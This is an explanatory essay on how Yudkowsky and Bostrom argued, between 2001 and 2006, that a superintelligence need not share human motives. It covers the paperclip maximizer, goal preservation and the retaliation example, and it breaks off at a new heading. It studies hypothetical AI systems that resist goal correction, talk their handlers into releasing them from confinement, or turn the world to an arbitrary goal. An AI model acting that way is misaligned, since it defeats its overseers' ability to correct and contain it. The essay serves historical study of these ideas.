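# Early warnings against expecting human motives in a superintelligence

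## What did people expect a superintelligence to want?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human. Scientists and novelists have speculated about such a mind since the middle of the twentieth century, often about when it might arrive and what it could do. Fewer people asked what it would want. Between 2001 and 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in the United States, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, warned that it need not want anything a human would want. However intelligent it was, it might lack self-interest, resentment, sympathy and a moral sense.

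That warning contains three claims that people often treat as one: that a mind with alien goals is possible, that such a mind is likely, and that it would be dangerous. Someone can think alien goals are possible but unlikely, or likely but harmless. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also arguing against firm ideas that readers around 2000 already had about what a thinking machine would be like.

### Goals, and the words for them

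Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition describes ability and does not mention any goal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves things that no individual could, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single integrated intellect. Bostrom pointed out that you cannot have a conversation with it. He left open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

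Asking what a mind wants requires separating its final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its subgoals, which it wants only because they help to reach a final goal. (The early texts usually call a final goal a "supergoal" or "top goal".) Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives the example of a commuter who opens her car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to make money. Suppose she wants the money to bring up her children, and wants her children to do well for its own sake. Then her children's welfare is the final goal, and everything from the car door to the salary is a subgoal. If she loses her keys, she drops the subgoal of driving and takes the train, but her final goal stays the same.

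Yudkowsky also illustrated the relation with numbers. Suppose an agent rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so that A is worth 14.81 to it. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, then E has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the rating of A falls to 19, the value of E drops to 8.35, although nothing about E itself has changed. A subgoal is valuable only for what it leads to, so an agent may gain or drop it as its circumstances and beliefs change, while its final goals can stay the same. He suspected that confusing subgoals with final goals caused many mistakes in speculation about AI.

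The scheme fits people only roughly. Human choices come out of a tangle of instincts, feelings and stated principles, and Yudkowsky thought there was no clear level at which to locate a person's final goals. Bostrom suspected that we might not have a top goal at all. Both thought an artificial mind could be much tidier.

The same texts use two more terms, anthropomorphism and Friendly AI. Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting human properties, in this case human motives, in something that is not human. Yudkowsky defined it as an error, writing that anthropomorphic thinking "mistakenly attributes" to minds in general what belongs only to human or evolved ones. The neutral sense is more useful because the dispute is about whether the expectation is a mistake. Friendly AI, with a capital F, is his name for an AI whose designers have given it benevolent final goals that it will keep, where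 benevolence means wanting people's good for its own sake. He meant the word "Friendly" to describe how the system would behave toward people, and it did not commit anyone to copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine.

### Who was discussing it around 2000

Very few people discussed the subject, and much of the talk took place on two internet mailing lists. The Extropians list, which began in the early 1990s, attracted people interested in life extension, space settlement and using technology to enhance human beings. Yudkowsky ran the other list, SL4, short for "shock level four", for people who were no longer startled by the most extreme of these prospects. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" was the circle's word for the moment when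 minds smarter than ours take over invention and the future stops being predictable.

The institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, which runs to well over two hundred pages, in June 2001. So little had been written on the subject that Yudkowsky's reading list had only two web texts specifically about Friendly AI, an essay on machine ethics by J. Storrs Hall and a criticism of that essay by Peter Voss. The long section of questions and answers grew out of objections Yudkowsky had met on mailing lists over the years.

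A few academic philosophers also took part, most prominently Bostrom. The bibliography of his 2003 paper has ten entries. Two are his own works, two are Yudkowsky's, and one is a debate from *Extropy Online*, the Extropians' magazine. The rest are mostly popular books about the technological future.

Films and popular science had given the general public several ideas about what a superintelligence would want. Three of them come up repeatedly in the circle's writing.

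### Three expectations

The most cheerful forecast came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected machines to be humanity's loving heirs. Platt recorded it in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for the magazine *Wired*. Around 2010, robots would be able to clean bathrooms and repair cars. By 2020 they would learn from experience, with internal signals of reward and punishment shaping what they liked to do. By 2030 they would plan ahead, using a model of the world that included their owners' feelings. A further generation would add real intelligence to this agreeable personality, and a robot would talk its owner out of bad decisions "because it loves you". By about 2040, robots would do every job at least as well as people.

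In Moravec's forecast, some company then goes bankrupt and leaves its robots in space unsupervised. They compete, evolve and become vastly more intelligent, and eventually they want the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long after that, but this did not trouble him. He said the machines would be interested in us as their ancestors, much as we are interested in the origins of life, and would probably re-create our whole civilisation in simulation. He denied that this amounted to extinction, any more than the arrival of a new generation of children does. In his book *Robot*, quoted in The Futurist (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values" and called them children of our minds. But Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said that Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein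 Kampf*.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was similarly optimistic, but for a different reason. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected people and machines to merge. Engineers would model new minds on the human brain, people would take on more and more artificial parts, and by the end of the twenty-first century there would be no clear line between humans and machines. In this view, the question of what machines would want from us hardly comes up, because they and we would be nearly the same.

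An older expectation was that machines would hate their makers. When Kirkus Reviews covered Moravec's *Robot* in 1998, the reviewer contrasted his robot benefactors with "the clanking metal menaces of B-movies", a type readers could be expected to know. It goes back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of flesh-like material, which a company sells in huge numbers as cheap labour. Their spokesman, Radius, refuses to have a master and wants to rule others. The robots rise up and kill every human being but one.

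By 2000 most people knew from films the story of machines turning against humans. In *Terminator 2* (1991) a military computer network becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. In *The Matrix* (1999) a program lectures a human prisoner on why humanity's time is over, like the dinosaurs'. Yudkowsky listed what screenwriters took for granted about AI. They assumed that an evil AI feels the need to justify itself to humans in speeches, that a good AI that turns evil acquires all the negative human emotions at once, and that any AI behaves like a person suppressing their feelings. He reasonably thought the machines in the *Terminator* films had too little personality to be proper examples, and the resentful machine that makes speeches is closer to *The Matrix*.

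Some people argued that a superintelligence would be selfish because any rational being is. Yudkowsky reported this as a common objection to Friendly AI. In his wording, any superintelligence will pursue its own pleasure and avoid its own pain, since "that is the only rational thing to do". He reconstructed the reasoning as saying that humans ultimately do everything for pleasure or to escape pain, and that pleasure and pain are necessary parts of any mind. Every AI, and every human intelligent enough to see the point, would therefore be completely selfish.

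He also recorded a subtler version, in which the internal signal that marks when a system has reached a goal is bound to become the real goal. Any system with goals needs such a signal. A machine that counts its successes would end up caring about the count, and might consume whole solar systems to store an ever larger number. Another version drew on economics. Market societies outperform command economies, so a population of self-interested AIs should outcompete one whose members share a single benevolent goal.

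The evidence for this third expectation is thinner than for the others. Moravec published his views under his own name, and anyone can watch the films. We know the egoist objection through Yudkowsky, who was trying to refute it and names nobody who held it. He may have tidied it up or chosen its weaker forms. Still, he spent many pages on it and related objections, which suggests that people on the lists were raising it.

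The three expectations contradict one another, but in each, a machine at least as intelligent as a person ends up with a motive that nobody gave it. In *Terminator 2*, the network gains a will to survive when it becomes self-aware. In the egoist argument, being rational is enough to give the machine its motive. Nobody in either case asks what final goal the builders gave the machine, or whether they gave it one.

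Moravec did explain why his household robots love their owners: programmers made them that way. When Platt pressed him about robot corporations that might cheat, he conceded that the arrangement was unstable and that everything would depend on how people built it. In these cases he attributed the robots' behavior to design. But he also expected a benign interest in humanity from robots evolving on their own in space, where no programmers would be shaping them. His only grounds for this were that the robots would be descended from us and extremely intelligent. Čapek gave his robots' hatred a cause beyond intelligence, since in the play a scientist has secretly altered some of them to make them more human. Later versions of the story mostly left that detail out.

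### Writers who left the motive open

Some earlier authors had not assumed that a superintelligence would have human motives. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reproduces a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Turing does not attribute any motive to them in that passage, kind or cruel. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", so he thought people would have to supply that aim. His better-known paper of 1965 described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines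 and leave human intellect far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped too soon. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted the passage and objected that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He did not say what it would want. He listed physical extinction as one possibility. He found the dream of a universe full of "benevolent gods" wonderful, but doubted that anyone could secure it by building rules into the machines. He also noticed that most speculation about superintelligence amounted to imagining a human-level mind running very fast, and he suspected that a superior mind would differ from ours in kind. He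 thought people could still set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, but they might not know beforehand which push was right.

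## What did the warnings of 2001 to 2006 say?

Vinge had doubted that anyone could know in advance how to set a superintelligence on a good course. Yudkowsky treated this as an engineering problem, and between 2001 and 2006 he and Bostrom wrote five texts about what goals such a machine might have and what could go wrong. The texts are a book-length design document, a survey of ways humanity might end, an email, a conference paper and a chapter for an academic collection. Many people know one sentence from the conference paper, about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but Bostrom claimed less in it than its fame suggests.

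### A design document, 2001

In September 2000, Yudkowsky interrupted work on a longer paper about building an AI and began *Creating Friendly AI*, which he meant to be a short companion piece on making such an AI friendly. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians list the following April that the companion had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as everything else in the project. He invited comments on the draft, and the institute launched version 1.0 on 15 June.

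Yudkowsky wrote the book as background to the institute's guidelines for AI developers. Most of it is about how to design a goal system that starts out benevolent and stays benevolent while the AI rewrites itself. He considered making decisions and learning from mistakes to be problems for AI research in general, because any useful AI has to do both. The problem specific to Friendly AI was building a machine that wants to learn what is right. He thought the programmers would almost certainly make errors, and such a machine could recover from them.

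He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic AI would send cars to whichever side causes fewer accidents, even if a programmer had got the answer wrong.

The warning about human motives is in the chapter "Beyond Anthropomorphism", which Yudkowsky opened by calling anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". He argued that selfishness and the urge to hit back are products of evolution, and that an AI would lack them unless somebody put them in. If you punched a young AI, he wrote, punching back "will not be instinctive". He thought nobody could keep a selfish mind enslaved, especially one able to rewrite itself, but that designers would have no need to enslave an AI without selfishness.

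An AI without human vices could still kill people. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller that regards congestion as bad in itself, rather than bad because it keeps people from getting where they want to go. It might run over pedestrians to speed up the cars. It would have nothing against pedestrians but would never have considered that running them over is bad.

Yudkowsky also discussed a scenario that a sceptic might raise, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He replied that the story is shocking only because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI has acted in an unfriendly way. People make that judgement using complicated mental machinery, and an AI that fully understood the machinery could make the same judgement. But the AI would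 also have to care about the judgement, which is why he put so much effort into what the AI would want.

The extreme scenarios in the book were partly a way to test designs. A careful accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, Yudkowsky designed for an extreme case, an AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours and commands technology that nobody could resist. Such an assumption gives no information about how probable the danger is, but he also believed that a very fast rise was the most likely course.

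### A calculator the size of the solar system, 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed disasters that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He had presented an early version in April 2001, the month Yudkowsky's draft appeared, and he cited the draft. He listed causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Engineered diseases and asteroids came lower.

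The three-sentence entry, which refers readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis, describes a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is nearly the same as the Riemann scenario. According to Bostrom, the programmers had mistakenly promoted a subgoal to a final goal. People who want a problem solved want the answer for some further purpose, and they want to be alive when it arrives. A machine whose final goal is the answer has no reason to pursue that further purpose, even if it knows what it is.

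Bostrom's argument in this passage assumes only that programmers can get a goal wrong and that the machine has the power to act on it. He did not mention alien motives. He wrote cautiously, using "might" and "could", and gave no probability for this particular disaster, although he thought it misguided to put the chance of some existential disaster below 25 per cent.

In the mass media's favorite story, robots of roughly human ability exterminate us in a conventional war. He dismissed this in a note as extremely unlikely. He suspected that people overrate any danger that would make a good film, and a machine that kills everyone while working on a calculation would not.

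### Paperclips on a mailing list, March 2003

In a discussion of hostile AI on the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected such AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion, apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the paperclip example without introducing or explaining it. In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, a mathematical design by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter for an agent that seeks reward within fixed limits on its computation. Yudkowsky described it as superhumanly effective, unalterably hostile and not sentient.

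He was describing what a hostile AI would be like and did not say how many AIs would be hostile. The remark also bears on Moravec's hope that our successors would carry on something of ours, since a machine that cares only about paperclips would carry on nothing of ours.

### Bostrom's conference paper, 2003

Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that summer at a conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany. The paper is six pages long in the proceedings, and Bostrom called it a cartoonish sketch. He wanted to explain why superintelligence would differ from every earlier technology, what goal its makers should give it, and whether they should hurry. He warned that treating a superintelligence as humanlike is "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

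Bostrom's remarks on motives are three sentences long and come seventh in a list of eight unusual features, after points such as that an artificial mind would cost almost nothing to copy. He observed that humans are rarely willing slaves, but saw "nothing implausible" about a superintelligence whose final goal is to serve humanity, or one particular human, and which has no wish to rebel. He also thought it "perfectly possible" that a superintelligence would want only something arbitrary, such as to make as many paperclips as it could, and would fight any attempt to change that goal. He concluded that, "for better or worse", artificial intellects need not share our motivational tendencies.

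The servant and the paperclip maker both lack normal human motives, but the servant would be welcome and the paperclip maker would be a catastrophe. Bostrom claimed only that each could exist, and did not estimate how often programmers would end up with either. His only support here for the claim that such minds are possible was that he could describe them and found nothing absurd in the description. A critic could reply that people can also describe perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible. Bostrom did not defend the point more fully until 2012.

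He made a separate point about psyches, meaning how a mind works regardless of what it wants. An artificial intellect might easily avoid some human errors and biases yet make mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". Its conscious life, if it had one, might be quite unlike ours. So a machine could want exactly what its owner wants and still do great harm through a mistake that no person would think to guard against.

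Bostrom thought a superintelligence could surpass human thinkers in ethics, but only "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". This condition limits his claim to moral questions that have correct answers, which someone could reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. Extra intelligence would be no advantage in dealing with any moral questions that have no such answers.

Where the condition holds, people who were unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Its makers would not always have to define its goal in detail, because it could help them work out what they had meant. This depends on the machine already having the goal of helping. Unless moral knowledge itself brings a motive to act on it, a superintelligence built to make paperclips could work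 out our considered moral judgements with great accuracy and use them only to predict what we would do.

Bostrom therefore wrote that it would be up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations, and that our entire future might depend on how they did it. The first superintelligence might have no rival, and it could kill, persuade or block anyone who interfered. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside, it might talk its handlers into releasing it. As "preliminary experimental evidence", he cited games in which Yudkowsky played the captive AI and persuaded volunteers to let him out. A few games between people are weak evidence about a superintelligence, though a more persuasive talker than Yudkowsky should do at least as well.

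Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to have friendliness as its top goal. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He saw little need to argue over the shares, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny portion would give someone a very long and very good life.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom also had to show that a friendly goal would last in a machine that could rewrite itself. He thought this was elementary. A rational agent judges every option, including replacing its top goal X with another goal Y, by how well it serves the agent's current goals. If the agent came to want Y, it would stop working for X. It therefore expects X to fare worse after the replacement, so it will not make the change.

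Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it expects to make a billion of them if it keeps that goal. If it changed its goal to making postage stamps, it would expect to make a billion stamps and perhaps a thousand paperclips. It has to decide while its goal is still paperclips, so it gives the stamps no value and keeps its goal, because a billion paperclips is more than a thousand. Bostrom illustrated this with friendship, arguing that someone who sets out to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

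Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in 2001 on a smaller case. He imagined an AI that has learned that hitting back sometimes serves its goals, and that considers whether to make hitting back automatic. The change would save about a millisecond each time, but the AI would sometimes hit back when doing so damaged its current goals, perhaps badly. Judging by those goals, the AI would almost certainly decide against the change.

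Bostrom argued only that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would not deliberately abandon it. A fault in its code, or a slow drift that it failed to notice, could still change the goal. He also wrote that changing one's top goal is "generally" irrational, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a machine that wants paperclips would do better by its own standard to give up that goal if a trustworthy stranger promised it two billion paperclips for doing so.

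Bostrom himself pointed out a more serious limit. The reasoning applies to an agent with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, so it doesn't necessarily apply to humans, who may not have one. He thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence that does have a top goal.

That advice has a drawback he did not discuss. The structure that preserves a good goal preserves a bad one just as firmly, so the paperclip maker resists correction for the same reason that the friend remains a friend. Designers who doubted they would get the goal right the first time might prefer a machine whose goals they could change.

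### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom described several ways of getting the goal wrong. The creators might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and produce the paperclip maker, which would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Or the machine might bring about a world that we would now call desirable, and people would discover too late to fix it that the world lacked something essential to human flourishing.

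Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point. Once built, a superintelligence could help with other dangers, above all advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. If nanotechnology came first, we would have to survive it without that help and face superintelligence afterwards.

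Bostrom gave no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying us and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, our chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger completely, our chance is 70 per cent. This comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If a few more years of research on goals would cut its risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, then letting nanotechnology come first gives 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and waiting is slightly better. Bostrom did not say how much delay he would accept to make superintelligence safer.

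He had reached the same conclusion in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable. Yudkowsky also wanted someone to build a superintelligence. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up the technology) with minus signs, and selective support for the right projects with a plus.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

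Many accounts credit Bostrom with the paperclip maker, but Yudkowsky says the idea was his own, as far as he knows. He makes the claim in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript that his institute published under its later name, MIRI. Yudkowsky's post of 11 March 2003 is the earliest public mention that anyone has found. Bostrom put his paper online within days of his conference, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. He must have written it some time earlier, though, so we can't tell from the post who had the idea first. His paper credits nobody for the paperclips.

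An older message may exist. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find one he remembered writing, about an AI that escapes its makers' control and ends up wanting tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Such a search was difficult for years because the website that held the Extropians archive blocked search engines, and none of the posts showed up in Google until a reader made a copy, according to a comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

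Someone later had an AI model search the Extropians and SL4 archives, and it found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. The search was not thorough. It dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but Yudkowsky's SL4 post *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, which seems to be from February 2004, already mentions "making lots of paperclips".

The editors of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, have changed their account of where the idea of the paperclip maker came from. Their article on it at one time named Bostrom's paper as the first description. A later version traced the idea to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and a still later one traced it to Yudkowsky's post.

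According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)*, Yudkowsky says he meant the example to be about people who give an AI some other goal, after which processes inside the AI settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. He rejects the common reading, in which somebody orders paperclips and gets far too many. Yudkowsky's remark of March 2003 gives no cause for the machine's obsession, so it cannot confirm his memory. Bostrom did name a cause, a mistake in designing the goal system, but he did not write that anyone had asked for paperclips.

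Yudkowsky therefore has the earliest known mention, but who invented the example remains uncertain. This matters little because the Riemann scenario of 2001 and the calculator scenario of 2002 already describe a machine that destroys humanity without malice, in pursuit of a goal.

### A chapter for an academic collection, 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters, one on AI and one on biases in how people think about risk. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the chapter on AI, brought the warning to readers who had never seen a futurist mailing list when Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

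Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, which he called mind design space. Human minds fill a tiny circle in one corner, and the term "AIs" covers nearly all the rest. He held that the size of this space makes it illegitimate to reason from how humans behave to how an AI would behave, which counts against hopeful predictions as much as fearful ones. He also mocked people who argue that a superintelligence will do something because it could, without giving any reason why it would want to. In his parody, they reason that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future must be full of giant cheesecakes.

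Yudkowsky also examined how a well-meaning team might fail. A programmer who sincerely believes in communism might give an AI the goal of establishing it. He pointed out that this goal mixes a value, that people should be happy, work fewer hours and have more wealth, with a prediction that communism will bring this about. An AI with communism as its final goal would keep imposing it after the prediction had failed. The Dexters would make the same mistake if they built a traffic AI whose final goal was to keep cars on the right.

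Programmers can also choose the right goal and still build a machine that pursues a different one. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness, for instance from facial expressions, and would then want to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, posted on SL4, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky maintained that he had, and that the problem affected learning from examples and from rewards in general. They disagreed about whether designers can reliably set a machine's first motives at all, which Bostrom had largely taken for granted in 2003.

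### "Need not" and "will not"

The five texts vary in how firmly they state their claims, and so do different passages of Bostrom's paper.

| Author | Year | Claim | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | An AI has no urge to hit back unless someone builds it in | "will not be instinctive" |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Programmers could give a superintelligence goals that lead it to wipe out humanity | "might make a mistake" |
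| Yudkowsky (email) | 2003 | A hostile AI would have nothing but intelligence, aimed at something like paperclips | Unhedged, but only about AIs that are hostile |
| Bostrom | 2003 | A superintelligence can lack humanlike motives | "need not" |
| Bostrom | 2003 | It could want nothing but paperclips | "perfectly possible" |
| Bostrom | 2003 | Its psyche could differ from ours | "may not" |
| Bostrom | 2003 | It could surpass us in moral thinking | "could", and only "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit" |
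| Bostrom | 2003 | If it starts with a friendly top goal, it stays friendly | "can be relied on" |
| Yudkowsky (chapter) | 2006 | Nobody can infer an AI's motives from human ones | Unhedged |

Bostrom's "need not" means that human motives are not inevitable in a superintelligence. He is right if a superintelligence without them is possible, even if every one ever built has them. Yudkowsky's "will not" is a prediction about machines that people might build, so a single AI that developed a temper without being designed to would count against him. He therefore had to explain why human drives would not appear on their own, and he looked to evolutionary biology for the reason.

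## Why would a machine lack human drives and emotions?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky based his answer on how natural selection produces a drive. When someone hits you and you get angry, for example, your blood races, adrenaline flows, your hands close into fists and your stance changes, all before you have thought about it. Other instincts keep the reaction roughly proportionate, so most people hit back with a fist and not a gun. Yudkowsky called a trait like anger a complex functional adaptation, meaning that it has many parts and does its job only when they work together.

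The machinery behind human drives and emotions spread among our ancestors, part by part, because the individuals who had those parts left more descendants. A program has no ancestors of that kind, and its source code contains what the programmers wrote and whatever follows from it. Yudkowsky thought a complex drive was no more likely to appear there by itself than pizzas were to start growing on palm trees. Anyone who predicts that an AI will have a human drive must therefore explain what would put it there.

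The argument is about drives, not behavior. An AI without anger might still hit somebody if it worked out that hitting would serve one of its goals. Hitting would be a subgoal, which the AI would drop as soon as it stopped being useful. Yudkowsky complained that people repeatedly overlooked this distinction in conversation. When he admitted that some behavior could be useful to an AI, they concluded that the AI would come to want it for its own sake.

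### The AI that gets punched

Yudkowsky used retaliation as his test case because most people can see that it is a human reaction. Suppose someone punches a very young AI in the nose. The AI notices an unexpected bad event and focuses on it. If it knows nothing about people, it might conclude that it should avoid standing in that spot next time.

An AI that knew a little more would realize that the attacker had aimed the fist, so it would follow if the AI moved. The AI could try to block the blow, change the attacker's decision, or remove the attacker's reason for punching. But it still might not recognize the punch as hostile. Yudkowsky imagined it asking whether the blow was necessary, and whether it ought to punch itself in the nose every so often. After a programmer had explained that punches do no good, it might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would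 not be an obvious solution, because the only direct effect is to injure a person, which does nothing for the AI.

In his other example, an AI controls a city's traffic. It regards congestion as bad. To reduce congestion it has to model it, and for that it needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory. A man who hates technology walks over and removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that this interferes with its modeling and therefore with its work on congestion. To hit back for the right reasons, it would have to understand much more:

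1. There is an "itself" to attack. The AI has subgoals about its memory and its programs, just as it has subgoals about the roads. It has no special reason to label the memory and programs "me", and it could as easily suppose that the man wants to injure its memory chips or the city's traffic.
2. Someone can be an opponent. Chess might teach it this, because each player wants to prevent whatever the other wants.
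3. The man and the AI are related to each other like two chess players. Yudkowsky considered this the real leap. People take it for granted because they are born seeing others this way.
4. Hitting back can pay. People are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit back. This is why the strategy called Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does well in repeated games. It succeeds only if some of the other players adjust to it.
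5. Hitting back would pay in this case. Onlookers who would excuse a man for returning a punch might demand that someone destroy a machine that did the same.

Yudkowsky expected that an AI would have read large parts of the internet, including thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. But he assumed it would learn this as a fact about humans, much as a biologist learns that salmon swim upstream to breed without wanting to do it herself.

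Yudkowsky thought an AI that found retaliation useful would still not make it automatic, because the small gain in speed would not make up for hitting back at the wrong times. In his account, people retaliate by instinct because our ancestors were hitting back long before they could reason, and genes cannot build up a piece of abstract knowledge one mutation at a time. The brain is also slow at doing things in sequence. At his figure of 200 steps a second, a hundred steps of reasoning would take half a second, which is too long in a fight. The brain compensates with trillions of connections that work at once and store ready-made responses. A two-gigahertz processor takes two billion steps a second, ten million times as many, so an AI running on one could go through its reasons again before every punch. He estimated that an instinct would make the AI only 0.01 per cent faster, or perhaps 1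 per cent.

Yudkowsky's point about speed does not hold up well today. He was picturing 32 processors working through explicit chains of reasoning. Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, which carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel and store a great many ready responses from training. Such a system can have habits that it does not derive from a goal each time, though that alone would not make the habits human.

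### Selfishness and loyalty

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean having goals that center on oneself, which is broader than greed. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so human instincts all center on an "I", which each of us takes to be ourselves. He compared a mind without this center to someone whose picture of the room leaves out their own body. If you pointed at such an AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn around to see what was behind it. If you asked a young one about its own welfare, it would say, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but find it no more persuasive.

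An AI can look after its own parts because they are useful, without valuing itself as a final goal, although a subgoal of that sort may look a lot like a drive. Yudkowsky made the comparison with his computer, which was very useful to him without being one of his final goals. This is enough to answer the objection that any mind with goals must value itself because it needs itself to reach them. He also argued that if self-concern came from a goal system turning back on itself, the system would value the goal system. People value the whole person, which makes sense if selection is the cause, because the whole person reproduces. This second argument is only suggestive, because nobody knows what a goal system that came to value itself would count as part of itself.

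Yudkowsky disputed the economic argument that selfish AIs would outcompete benevolent ones. He said benevolent AIs could also send resources to whichever AI among them used those resources best, and could trade with one another when it served their shared goal. He thought humans depend on markets because they are selfish to begin with, and trade gets selfish creatures to cooperate.

The same reasoning applies to some of our better motives, such as loyalty. Yudkowsky thought that any intelligent agent would have a reason to stay on good terms with others about as strong as itself, even an AI that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. But human friends also stick together when they no longer benefit from it. He suspected that selection had favored such loyalty because luck changes and because people prefer allies who will not desert them. An AI would have this kind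 of loyalty only if its programmers, or an evolutionary history like ours, had produced it. Otherwise it might be a good ally only as long as it needed us.

### Pain and pleasure

The egoist argument depended on pleasure and pain being necessary parts of any mind. Yudkowsky noted that pain makes us less likely to repeat whatever led to it, warns us of damage, and forces us to pay attention.

He then tried to show that reasoning could serve the same purpose as pain and pleasure. Suppose an AI is crossing a room, gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It can work out that the distraction delayed it, and in future give more weight to the part of its program that had been suggesting it look at the floor. It can also work out that walking on the broken toe would worsen the damage and stop it from crossing other rooms, so it limps and arranges a repair. Reasoning could also do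 things that pain and pleasure cannot, such as improving a method that nearly worked. On his account, humans have automatic pain because it evolved long before anyone could reason like this.

If he was right, a mind could learn and protect itself without feeling pain. Pleasure and pain would then be unnecessary, but engineers might still choose to build minds that have them.

In the subtler version of the argument, a machine comes to care only about its internal count of successes. Yudkowsky objected that if the machine can come to care about the count instead of the successes, it can also come to care about its belief about the count, with no natural stopping point. He also argued that the machine would foresee the problem. A machine that wants to prevent traffic accidents can imagine a future self that wants only a high count. It would judge that future by how many accidents happened in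 it, and so would see it as bad.

This reply works for a machine that already has a goal about the outside world, but not for one designed to seek reward from the start, like Hutter's AIXI-tl. Yudkowsky also conceded that faults that make a mind value something inside itself may be more common than faults that make it value some random object.

### Self-serving beliefs and rebellion

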